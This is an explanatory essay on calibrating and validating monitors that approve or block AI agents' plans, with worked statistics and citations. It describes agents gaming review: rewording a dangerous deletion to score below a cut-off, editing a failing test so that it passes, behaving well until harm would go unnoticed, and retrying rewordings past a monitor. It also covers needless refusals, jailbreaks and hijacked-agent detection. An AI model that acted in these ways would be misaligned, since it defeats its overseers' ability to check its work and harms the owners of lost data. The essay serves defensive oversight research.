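The expert already remembered enough to make the better forecast, but focusing on the plan had kept him from using it. The outcomes of similar projects reflect omitted details, surprises and departures from the plan, even if nobody can list them in advance. A reviewer of the branch plan would ask how often this agent's past clean-ups on the server had needed repair. If 12% had, she should start with a 12% estimate that this one will too, however tidy its four lines look.

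That starting point is the same for every plan in the class. She can use it to predict about 12 repairs in the next 100 clean-ups, but she still has to look at the branches to find out which clean-ups will need them.

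## When do past outcomes support a rule?

As Recht points out, anyone who uses a statistical rule is asserting that the future will be like the past. For an agent's plans, that assertion can be false for several reasons. Reviewers may have blocked the plans that would have gone wrong, or the worst outcomes may be too rare to have happened yet. The company may have replaced the agent since collecting the records. The agent may also have learned which plans the rule approves.

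### Plans that never ran

Suppose a company's agents proposed 1,000 deletions of temporary files and 1,000 deletions of server branches chosen by a pattern. Reviewers approved all the file deletions, but they approved a branch deletion only if the team confirmed that the branch had a tested backup. Nobody recorded the reviewers' conversations with the team.

| Kind of plan | Would do harm if run | Approved | Did harm | Recorded rate | True rate |
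|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete temporary files | 20 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| Delete server branches by pattern | 300 of 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 30% |

A rule fitted to the approved plans would rate the branch deletions half as risky as the file deletions, and would allow both at the earlier 4.8% cut-off. If the company replaced its reviewers with this rule, the 900 branch deletions they used to block would go ahead, and 299 of them would do harm.

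A rule based on past outcomes estimates how often a kind of plan does harm after a reviewer has approved it, but the company needs to know how often it would do harm if nobody had checked. This mismatch is called the selective labels problem. The two rates can differ widely when reviewers use facts that aren't in the record, so careful, well-informed reviewers can leave a more misleading record than careless ones.

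A company can still use such a record to test a rule stricter than its reviewers. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes working with a lender that wanted to automate its small loans. The lender could look up whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer approved and the algorithm would have refused, but it had no repayment record for loans that an officer refused and the algorithm would have approved.

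*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in bail decisions. Its method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the people a lenient judge released, so the court knows what each of them did. The algorithm then detains the riskiest of them until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. Here is the same comparison for two plan reviewers who each receive 1,000 plans, again with invented counts.

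| Who decides | Approved | Harmful among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lenient reviewer | 900 | 60 |
| Lenient reviewer, then the rule blocks 100 more | 800 | 30 |
| Strict reviewer | 800 | 45 |

Every plan in the comparison ran, so all the outcomes are known. The rule lets through 15 fewer harmful plans than the strict reviewer, although some of the credit belongs to the lenient reviewer, who had already blocked 100 plans. The comparison is fair only if both reviewers get similar plans, which a company can arrange by assigning plans at random.

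*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to help compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's. In one simulation, following the algorithm would have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. These figures depend partly on estimates of what people jailed by judges would have done if the algorithm had released them.

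Contraction doesn't work for a kind of plan that every reviewer blocks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) offers a partial fix, which is to treat cases that experts consistently refuse as if they had gone badly. This would stop the rule from rating those plans as safe, but the rule would also repeat the reviewers' shared mistakes.

A more reliable fix is to run a few of the blocked plans. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses AI systems in which one component decides which actions run and then learns from the results. If that component wrongly scores an action as bad, the action never runs and nothing corrects the score, so the paper proposes giving every action some minimum chance of running. In the branch example, running 1% of the 900 blocked deletions would mean nine runs, about three of them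 harmful. That would be enough to show that the 1% estimate is wrong, but it is reasonable only if the company can undo the damage.

### Harm that is too rare to count

Suppose one command in 10,000 destroys something nobody can restore. A company that records 10,000 commands has a 37% chance of seeing no such loss. It must record about 30,000 commands to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

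Estimating the rate takes far more cases. For a rare event with true rate *p*, the 95% margin of error after *n* cases is about 1.96√(*p*/*n*). For a margin of 20% of *p*, *n* must be about 96/*p*, which is 960,000 commands when *p* is 1 in 10,000.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. The chance of *n* commands in a row doing no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

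*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Even after 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI control policies, uses the same calculation for a simulated robot. About 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the robot fails less than 5% of the time. One failure raises the number of runs needed to 77, and three failures raise it to 132.

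The earlier invented record had 5,950 deletions. Even if none had caused a permanent loss, the true rate of permanent loss could be about 1 in 2,000. Only 50 of those deletions had all six warning signs, so the true rate for that group could be about 6% even if none of the 50 had caused a permanent loss.

Whether a clean record is good enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If losing the production database is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a command, the company should block any command with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that loss. To approve a kind of command on its record alone, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs of that kind. Those runs must also be reasonably independent, since deleting the same scratch folder 30,000 times reveals little about the risk of deleting anything else. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates similar limits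 for multi-step tasks and warns that they hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, including the assumption that results carry over to new conditions.

A long record with many failures can also lack the kind that happens next. A standard method, Good–Turing, estimates the chance that the next run will fail in a new way by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 30 types have each appeared once in 1,000 runs, that chance is about 3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often testers check it. In its trial on records of agents' work, an AI judge's findings produced 538 categories of failure, far more than anyone would be likely to list by hand.

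### How quickly a record goes out of date

A rule's cut-off can stop working as soon as a company updates its model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the underlying model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell by at least half, which would usually mean the probe also missed more harmful requests.

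The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of that ranking alone would have missed the problem. Eight of the ten increases came from the first of two batches of updates. The batches differed in the kind of update and the format of the requests, so the reason for this uneven split is unclear.

Attackers can make a record out of date even if the company changes nothing. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used one month of data from 2023 to train a filter to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. When they left the filter unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels prevented most of the increase, though they warn that this fails against completely new attacks.

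New tools and tasks can make a rule even less reliable. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on one collection of agent runs and tested them on another. They measured the chance that a detector rates a hijacked run above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them scored 0.996 when trained and tested on the second collection, so those runs did contain patterns it could learn. A language-model monitor trained on neither collection scored 0.930.

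The two collections differed in almost every way, including how the researchers had produced the runs and defined an attack, so this was a harsher test than a routine update would be. But unfamiliar tools also mattered by themselves. When fewer than about half of the tools were familiar, the detectors that had been best became the worst. Some of them had learned to rely on tool names and had not been trained to handle unfamiliar ones. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely fixed this.

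Some trained guards transfer well. The guard in *HazardAuditor* (2026) was right between 86.5% and 95.5% of the time on four agents, and *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports that a guard tuned on one model also reduced successful attacks on others. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tested a defence built from 55 file-handling tasks on eight other kinds of tool, such as databases and online shops. Without a defence, 41.0% to 63.4% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, no more than 13.3% succeeded for any kind of tool.

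These guards use language models, which, unlike a score based on a few recorded facts, may recognise a dangerous action even when the tool is new. But a language model trained as a guard can still do badly on unfamiliar material. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that general-purpose models judged agents' runs much better than existing specialised guards, probably because most of those guards had learned from short conversations.

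Changes to an agent also make rare harm harder to measure. A company that replaces its agent's model every six months would need about 165 comparable commands a day to collect 30,000 before the next replacement. It could keep using older records if it checks that they still apply. *agent-risk* (2026) discusses one check, which compares the estimated harm from a changed agent with the harm in live runs. But errors at different points in a run can cancel out, so close overall agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right for every kind of step.

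### When the agent learns what the rule approves

Deleting old branches from the shared server got 5 points, or a 12% risk, on the invented score. An agent could lower that to 3 points, or 2%, by naming every branch instead of using a pattern and copying the branches to a folder that the server empties every night. The plan would then pass the rule, even though the branches and their copies would be gone by the next morning.

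In the past, deletions may have been safer when the plan named its targets and backups because careful people both wrote such plans and deleted safely. Once an agent includes these details to pass review, the old safety rates no longer apply. This can happen without the agent understanding the rule or intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards approval reinforces whatever wording gets approved.

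Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose the rule wrongly approves one in ten rewordings of a dangerous plan, independently each time. An agent that tries three versions has a 27% chance of getting at least one approved, and an agent that tries ten has a 65% chance. This is a good reason to limit retries, as Claude Code does when it returns to the user after three blocks in a row.

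*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to fix a bug without changing the tests. The agent edits the failing test instead, so the test passes and the bug remains. This result would satisfy a rule that counts passing tests as a sign of safety.

A company can make the rule harder to game by scoring facts that its own software checks. For example, the software could restore a branch from the backup rather than accept the plan's statement that a backup exists. The company should also keep the rule's verdicts out of the agent's training, for the same reason that MONA keeps later rewards out. If unusually many plans score just below the cut-off, someone should look at them closely.

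Nobody seems to have measured how quickly an agent learns to get past a rule for judging plans that was fitted to past outcomes. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents' runs and found only one that tested attackers who adapt to the detector. The danger that agents will learn to get past such a rule is therefore an inference from reward hacking and from the way jailbreaks evolve.

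### Ways to get the missing outcomes

A company can run blocked plans in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. This supplies outcomes that are missing because of selective labels, without putting anyone's work at risk. But a sandbox only shows harm to things it contains. It would show that a deletion removes a branch, but not that a colleague's laptop held the only other copy. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the sandbox.

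Replay could also show what a blocked step would have done, but it needs an environment that software can restore exactly, like the simulation that Canale and Soulis used. A live server and its users can rarely be restored this way. Even in the simulation, only 103 of 143 candidate runs gave consistent enough results to use. After five harmless continuations, the chance of harm could still be as high as 45% by the formula for clean records.

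Another source is records of near misses, such as the deletion of unmerged work that a colleague happened to have saved. Dai and Wang built 15 rules from 461 reviewed failures of coding agents. Each rule sets out when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. They then ran Claude Code on 100 other tasks, three times with the rules and three times without.

| Result | Without rules | With rules |
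|---|---:|---:|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs completed correctly throughout | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Runs with needless refusals | 0% | 19.3% |

The rules clearly helped, but every task contained a planted trap, and the new tasks came from the same collection as the old ones. In ordinary work the rules would have fewer problems to prevent, but needless refusals might be just as common. The company also can't estimate an action's risk from a file of failures alone, because the file doesn't show how often the same action did no harm. To estimate that, it has to record a sample of uneventful runs too.

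A company can also fit its rule to a more common, less serious harm. Suppose 1% of deletions remove unmerged work, and in 1% of those cases nobody has another copy, so 1 in 10,000 deletions causes a permanent loss. Estimating how often deletions remove unmerged work to within 20% takes about 9,600 deletions, while estimating the rate of permanent loss directly takes about 960,000. The company can estimate how often unmerged work has no other copy without deleting anything, by checking a sample of unmerged branches. This works only if those branches resemble the ones agents delete.

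A substitute measure can also distort the rule. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a medical tool that chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. White patients were more likely to seek treatment, so they had higher predicted costs than equally sick Black patients. Similarly, a rule fitted to complaints about deleted branches would underrate the danger to people who rarely complain or haven't noticed the loss yet.

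### Which method has the better claim

| Kind of plan | Best first choice | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and reversible | Outcome-fitted rule | Predictions about people; inference for agents |
| Frequent and irreversible | Hand-written limit, with a fitted rule for what it allows | Arithmetic and a few tests on agents; bail decisions for the fitted part |
| Novel, with no comparable record | Holistic review, one small step at a time | Tests of monitors on unfamiliar runs |
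| From an agent that may be trying to pass review | Hand-written limit on what the agent can reach | Small training experiments; inference from jailbreaks |

Rules fitted to past outcomes are best supported for frequent, reversible actions, such as edits to files with saved versions. The company soon has thousands of outcomes, and it can run some plans that the rule would block with little risk of lasting harm. It can also refit the rule after every update. The main evidence that such a rule would beat holistic review is the long record of comparisons between the two in psychology, medicine and hiring. None of those comparisons involved an AI monitor, so the company should test whether adding a monitor's score improves the rule. For actions that almost never do harm, such as reading a file, a hand-written rule that allows them is simpler and probably just as good.

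Some actions, such as sending money and deleting production data, are frequent but irreversible. The company can't carry out blocked plans for these actions as an experiment, and it may never have enough cases to measure the worst losses. A hand-written limit, such as "no deletion in production without a tested backup", doesn't require an estimate of a very small risk. Such a limit works better if software enforces it. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail that acted while agents ran did better than written instructions with all six models tested. It corrected 19.9% of failures and raised false alarms in 0.5% of cases. But many of those failures were missing or repeated tool calls, so the result supports software enforcement more than any particular limit.

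Among the actions that the limit allows, a rule fitted to past outcomes can still help with harms that happen often enough to measure, such as emails sent to the wrong customer. The bail studies support this by analogy. Bail decisions were serious and hard to reverse, but enough released defendants got into trouble for researchers to compare an algorithm with judges.

For novel plans, holistic review is preferable mainly because there are no past outcomes to fit a rule to. Human reviewers also lack the practice with feedback that reliable intuition requires. The best evidence for using a monitor is that the one Abbasi and colleagues tested did well on runs where the trained detectors failed. But in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky and Slor (2026) found that agents' ability to do tasks safely generalised to new tasks much less well than their ability to do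 them at all, in experiments with simulated drones and customer records. An agent's success on familiar work is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe on something new. The reviewer can rely less on judgement by approving only a small, reversible first step, and by using a fitted rule for any later steps that resemble past ones.

A good record offers little reassurance about an agent that may be trying to pass review. The 3/*n* formula assumes that harm is as likely in later runs as in the recorded ones, but an agent that can tell when a mistake would go unnoticed might behave well for 30,000 runs and badly after that. Limiting access is the safest starting point, because an agent that lacks the password to the production database can't use it to delete the database, however convincing its plan is. Limits based on a command's text are weaker, because the agent can often write the same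 command another way. A monitor should still review the actions that the agent's access allows, preferably without seeing the agent's explanations, but the company should assume that the monitor will sometimes approve a plan written to fool it.

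## How to calibrate a monitor and choose when it blocks

The earlier examples blocked any plan with more than about a 4.8% chance of harm. A monitor can apply a cut-off like that only if its scores are probabilities, so that about 5 in 100 of the plans it rates at 5% would cause harm. Raw scores rarely work this way. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026), which studies monitors that read a model's internal activity, warns against treating such a reading as the probability of failure, because the outcome also depends on the agent's situation, including which actions it can take. Somebody has to compare the scores with actual outcomes before choosing a cut-off.

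### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose 3% of an agent's plans do harm and a monitor rates every plan at 3%. The monitor is perfectly calibrated, since 3% of the plans it rates at 3% do harm. But it can't be used to decide which plans to block, because a plan to wipe the server gets the same score as a plan to rename a file, and any cut-off would block every plan or none. The monitor lacks discrimination, which Abbasi and colleagues measured as the chance that a harmful case outscores a harmless one. On that measure it gets 0.5, counting ties as half.

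The opposite failure is easier to repair. If a monitor rates every harmless plan at 90% and every harmful one at 95%, it ranks them perfectly, but anyone who blocks at 50% will block them all. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), a classifier that read the internal activity of a Qwen model ranked unsafe cases above safe ones almost without error. But at a cut-off carried over from a different setting, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) was 50%, no better than chance. Choosing a new cut-off with 24 examples, and changing nothing else, raised balanced accuracy on 96 other examples to 97.2%.

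### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, used earlier in Recht's proof, measures both qualities at once. It averages (*p* − *y*)² over all plans, so a lower score is better. Suppose a monitor rates ten plans, and three of them turn out to do harm.

| Stated risk | Plans | Harmful | Observed rate | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.84 |

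The sum is 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.09. A monitor that rated all ten plans at the base rate of 30% would score 0.21.

Weather forecasters split this score into three parts. Let *n*ₖ be the number of plans with stated risk *p*ₖ, *o*ₖ the share of them that did harm, and *o* the base rate. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)²
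- uncertainty = *o*(1 − *o*)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015. Resolution measures how far the monitor's groups differ from the base rate, and is 0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and doesn't depend on the monitor. The total is 0.015 − 0.135 + 0.21 = 0.09, as before. For the monitor that always states the base rate, reliability and resolution are both 0, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.21.

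Restating the two risks as 0% and 75% would remove the reliability term and lower the score to 0.075. That would be a mistake with only ten plans because, by the formula for clean records, six harmless plans in a row are compatible with a true risk as high as 39%.

The Brier score is also insensitive when harms are rare. If 1 plan in 1,000 does harm, a monitor that always assigns a 0.1% probability of harm scores 0.000999, and one that always assigns zero scores 0.001000. The difference is negligible, even though the monitor that assigns zero will never block anything. For rare harms, it is better to examine the plans near the cut-off directly.

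### Defining the harm

Before collecting any data, a company has to decide what the monitor should predict. "Somebody has to restore a deleted branch within 30 days" is a usable definition because two people who check the same records will usually agree on whether it happened, whereas "the plan was unsafe" lets each reviewer apply their own standard.

The definition also determines what the probabilities mean. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a monitor for agents that operate a phone. Annotators labelled each proposed tap or swipe as harmful or harmless from the user's goal and the current screen, without seeing what happened afterwards, so hindsight could not affect the labels. But when a monitor calibrated on these labels gives actions a 5% score, it means that annotators would label about 5% of them as harmful, which may differ from the share that do damage.

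The company must also choose whether to calibrate the monitor on single actions or whole sessions. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, a harmless session of ten actions has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that more data on single actions can't fix this, because it measures the error rate per action rather than per session. If a false alarm interrupts the whole session, the company should calibrate on whole sessions.

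### Collecting outcomes, including from plans that looked safe

Staff normally investigate only the plans that a monitor flags, which shows them how many of its alarms were justified but not how many harmful plans it missed. To estimate that number, they also have to check a random sample of the plans it didn't flag.

Suppose that, during a trial on plans the team can undo, a monitor scores 10,000 plans without blocking any. Staff investigate all 200 that score above the proposed cut-off and find that 40 did harm. They also investigate a random 490 of the other 9,800 and find one more. Each plan in the random sample stands for 20, so the best estimate is that the monitor missed 20 of 60 harmful plans, or one third. This estimate is very rough, because finding one harmful plan in a sample this size is compatible with anything up to about 110 missed plans. Without the sample, though, the monitor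 would have appeared to miss nothing. When staff later fit a correction to these records, they should count each plan from the random sample 20 times.

If reviewers are already blocking plans, the company again faces the selective labels problem, because it can't see what the blocked plans would have done. To find out, it needs to run them in a sandbox or deliberately let a few go ahead.

Random audits are routine in surveys and factory inspection, but studies of agents tend to use test sets with far more harmful cases than real work would contain. For example, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested a plan monitor in *NEXUS* on 128 synthetic plans, 103 of them unsafe.

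### Comparing and correcting the scores

To check calibration, staff group plans by stated risk and compare each group's average stated risk with the share of its plans that did harm. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap weighted by group size. In the ten-plan example, it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 percentage points.

The choice of groups affects how well a calibration check works. NEXUS sorted 128 plans into 15 equal ranges, which leaves an average of fewer than nine plans per range. Equal ranges also work poorly for rare harms, because nearly every plan falls into the lowest range, and a monitor that confuses a 0.1% risk with a 5% risk will look well calibrated. Narrow ranges around the intended cut-off are more useful.

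There are two common ways to correct the scores. Logistic correction, also known as Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve:

corrected risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the raw score, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to match past outcomes. Isotonic correction replaces the scores with observed rates, but never gives a higher score a lower corrected risk. If a group with higher scores has a lower observed rate than its neighbour, the method merges the two groups, as with the middle rows of this invented record.

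| Raw score | Plans | Harmful | Observed rate | Isotonic correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 1% |
| 40% | 200 | 8 | 4% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 200 | 6 | 3% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 12% |

Isotonic correction can fit any rising pattern, but it needs more data because chance easily distorts small groups. Neither method improves discrimination, because neither moves a low-scoring plan above a high-scoring one.

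NEXUS is a rare published example of this step for agents' plans. Its risk score combines nine facts about a plan, such as length, estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible.

| Scores | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw | 8.5 points | 0.051 |
| Logistic correction | 1.3 points | 0.041 |
| Isotonic correction | 1.2 points | 0.038 |

Always predicting the base rate would have scored 0.157, so even the raw scores were informative. The researchers kept the logistic correction because they had only 60 plans to fit it on and thought isotonic correction might overfit.

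These figures need some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, a monitor that blocked whenever the corrected score reached 0.70 caught only about 39 of the 103 unsafe plans, so the other 64 must have scored below 0.70. Those 64 plans alone would make the Brier score at least 0.045, which is higher than the 0.041 in the table, so the two results can't both describe the same scores on the same plans.

A bigger problem for anyone using such a monitor is that four in five of the test plans were unsafe. If the base rate changes but harmful and harmless plans otherwise look the same, the odds that a given plan is harmful change in proportion to the base-rate odds. The base-rate odds were 103 to 25 in the test. If 1 in 1,000 real plans were harmful, they would be 1 to 999. A plan that the monitor rates at 50% would then have about a 0.02% chance of doing harm, and one rated at 99% would have only about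 a 2.3% chance. A company can often correct most of this error by refitting *b* on its own plans.

### Testing on new cases

A correction will always look good on the cases used to fit it, so the company has to test it on others. Gao did this with monitors that read an agent's internal activity just after it had received a planted instruction. The agent attempted each AgentDojo task ten times, and a task counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt. The cut-offs were meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks, but the main monitors raised them on 18.7% to 20.0% of new tasks. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate as high as 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks must have differed from the old ones in some way that raised the false-alarm rate.

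A monitor can distinguish harmful from harmless cases well overall and still miss the harmful ones at a strict cut-off. One monitor had a discrimination score of 0.92, but at the cut-off intended for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 tasks in which an attempt went wrong. The discrimination score averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, whereas a strict cut-off depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If those score higher than most harmful cases, the cut-off has to be set above most harmful cases too, and the monitor misses them.

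Setting a strict cut-off also takes many harmless cases. If a company sets the cut-off at the highest score among *m* independent harmless sessions, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% is at most 0.95^*m*, which drops below 5% only when *m* reaches 59. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks, so the procedure did not set a cut-off. A company that wanted the same confidence in a 0.4% false-alarm rate would need about 750 harmless sessions.

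The test has to be repeated whenever the model changes, because Shire and Kim found that updates can shift false-alarm rates even when a monitor's ranking of cases stays almost the same.

### Cut-offs with a guarantee

Conformal risk control, a method from statistics, chooses a cut-off that limits the average rate of harm even if the scores are badly calibrated. Feng and colleagues applied it to phone agents. Given *n* labelled actions and a harm budget α, the method picks the highest cut-off for which:

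(harmful actions approved + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and the monitor approves it. With 1,075 actions and a budget of 5%, the cut-off may let through up to 52 harmful ones. In an experiment on a set of that size, harmful actions that went ahead made up 2.42% of all proposed actions, and the agent carried out 89.95% of its proposals without interruption.

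The guarantee covers only CORA's cut-off, not its second model, which examines blocked actions and can let them proceed. In an experiment with this model and the same cut-off, 93.30% of actions ran and the harm rate was 5.67%, over the budget. If both experiments used the same actions, nearly all of the extra actions that ran were harmful.

A 5% budget also gives little protection when harm is rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor can approve everything and stay far below 5%. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the formula requires at least 9,999 labelled actions, and with exactly that many, the cut-off must block every harmful one among them. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports the opposite problem in a test on medical questions, where the model failed more often than the budget allowed. No method that stayed within the budget throughout could let any of its answers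 through.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, distinguish two guarantees. The basic one holds on average over the sets of labelled cases a company might have collected, so a company with an unlucky set may exceed its budget. The stricter one holds for, say, 95% of those sets, but blocks more and usually needs more data. Schirmer and colleagues also found that a single calibrated cut-off performed about as well as more complicated monitors, but its performance depended on the quality of the score. At a false-alarm rate of around 30%, a specialised checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions to maths problems, while a score based on the answering model's own confidence caught about half. The tests covered maths answers and chats, so the results may not apply to agents' plans.

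Both versions assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. They also apply only to averages, which can hide the failures that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays invoices. If recipients make up 2% of the fields it fills in, the agent could get every one wrong and still stay within a 5% limit on errors across all fields. The paper proposes a separate limit for each kind of field, which requires enough labelled examples of each.

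### Adjusting the monitor as outcomes arrive

Another approach drops the assumption that the future resembles the past. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, make the system stricter after each harmful action and slightly more lenient after each harmless one. If λ is the strictness, ℓ is 1 after harm and 0 otherwise, and α is the target rate:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

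The number η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5%, each harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 harmless actions offset one harmful action. That ratio keeps the long-run rate at no more than about 5%, even if the agent's work changes.

In text-based adventure games, the rate of ethical violations was 6.2% with a 5% target, 10.9% with a 10% target and 12.7% with a 15% target. In a coding test, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, and the most thorough patch had about a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw. Ten weaker models rated every patch. With a 5% target, the system chose a flawed patch 5.0% of the time.

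The system with the 5% target solved 14.3% of the problems, about half the 29.0% solved by always choosing the most thorough patch. Always choosing the quickest patch, which never had a planted flaw, solved 12.0%. The system met its target mostly by falling back on the quick patch.

This method learns only from harm that has happened and that somebody has noticed. With a target of 1 in 10,000, it would become stricter only after a disaster. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It suits frequent, reversible harms better, such as deletions that somebody can undo within the hour.

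### Deriving the blocking threshold

The earlier 4.8% cut-off came from treating a missed harm as 20 times as bad as a needless block. For any other costs, let *p* be the chance that an action does harm, *c* the cost of blocking it needlessly and *h* the cost of letting harm through. On average, blocking costs (1 − *p*)*c* and approving costs *ph*, so blocking is cheaper when *ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to:

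*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

With *c* = 1 and *h* = 500, the cut-off is 1/501, or about 0.2%. This cut-off is right if a needless block wastes two minutes and the harm would take about 17 hours to repair. Only the ratio of *h* to *c* matters, so a company can measure both in minutes, money or any other unit.

The formula comes from decision theory and needs no experiment to support it, but its inputs, the risk of an action and the harm from a mistake, are hard to estimate. A monitor that reports risk in whole percentages gives 0.1% and 0.4% the same rating. By the earlier formula for margins of error, confirming a 0.2% risk to within a fifth of its value would take about 48,000 actions with that rating. The harm from a mistake also varies from case to case. A needless block does little harm when the agent can try another way, but it may do a lot in the middle of an urgent repair.

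A company might prefer to ask a person about doubtful actions, but this is worthwhile only if the person is paying attention. Suppose that asking carries a loss of 0.3 relative to a block, the figure NEXUS uses, and that the person always answers correctly. With the same *c* and *h*, asking has the lowest expected loss for any risk between 0.06% and 70%. Now suppose that the person refuses only 13.6% of harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's study, and never refuses a harmless one. Asking is then better than approving only when the risk is above about 0.44%, and better than blocking only when the risk is below about 0.16%. No risk satisfies both conditions, so asking is never the best choice.

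### Why most blocks are mistakes

When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even a good monitor blocks are harmless. Anthropic's published figures for auto mode are a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with those rates would block 83 of the 100 harmful actions in every 100,000, along with about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About five blocks in six would therefore be mistakes. That share depends heavily on the 1-in-1,000 rate, which is an assumption.

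| Harmful actions | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

A monitor like this can still be well worth having. With *c* = 1 and *h* = 500, the 400 false blocks cause a loss of 400 and the 17 missed harmful actions cause a loss of 8,500, for a total of about 8,900. Without the monitor, the 100 harmful actions would cause a loss of 50,000. The 0.2% cut-off lies between the chance that an approved action is harmful, about 0.02%, and the chance that a blocked one is, 17%.

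The same arithmetic can show whether auto mode's second stage is worthwhile. The fast filter alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, so on these assumptions its errors would be as bad as about 11,800 needless blocks. The second stage releases about 8,090 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones that the filter had flagged. About 0.13% of the released actions are therefore harmful, which is below the cut-off, so releasing them is right. If a missed harm were more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block, the company would do better with the filter alone. This break-even point is very approximate because the miss rates come from only 52 actions.

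False blocks do more damage when they go to a person than when they go back to the agent. A person who finds that five in six alarms are false may stop reading them carefully, and the count of missed harms then has to include the real alarms that person dismisses.

### Rating features separately and combining them by formula

For a plan with several risks, a company can ask a monitor or a reviewer to rate each one and leave the combination to a formula. For the plan to delete old branches, the ratings might run from 0 to 1 and answer three questions: whether anybody still needs a branch (*A*), whether the team would be unable to restore it (*B*), and whether the agent may have picked the wrong branches (*C*). A logistic formula with invented weights would be:

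log-odds of harm = −7 + 2.5*A* + 2*B* + 1.5*C*

| Version of the plan | *A* | *B* | *C* | Estimated risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As written | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 10.9% |
| With a tested backup | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| With a backup, after the owners confirm the list | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.14% |

At the 0.2% cut-off, only the last version passes. The formula estimates only harm, so checking whether the user authorised the deletion remains a separate step.

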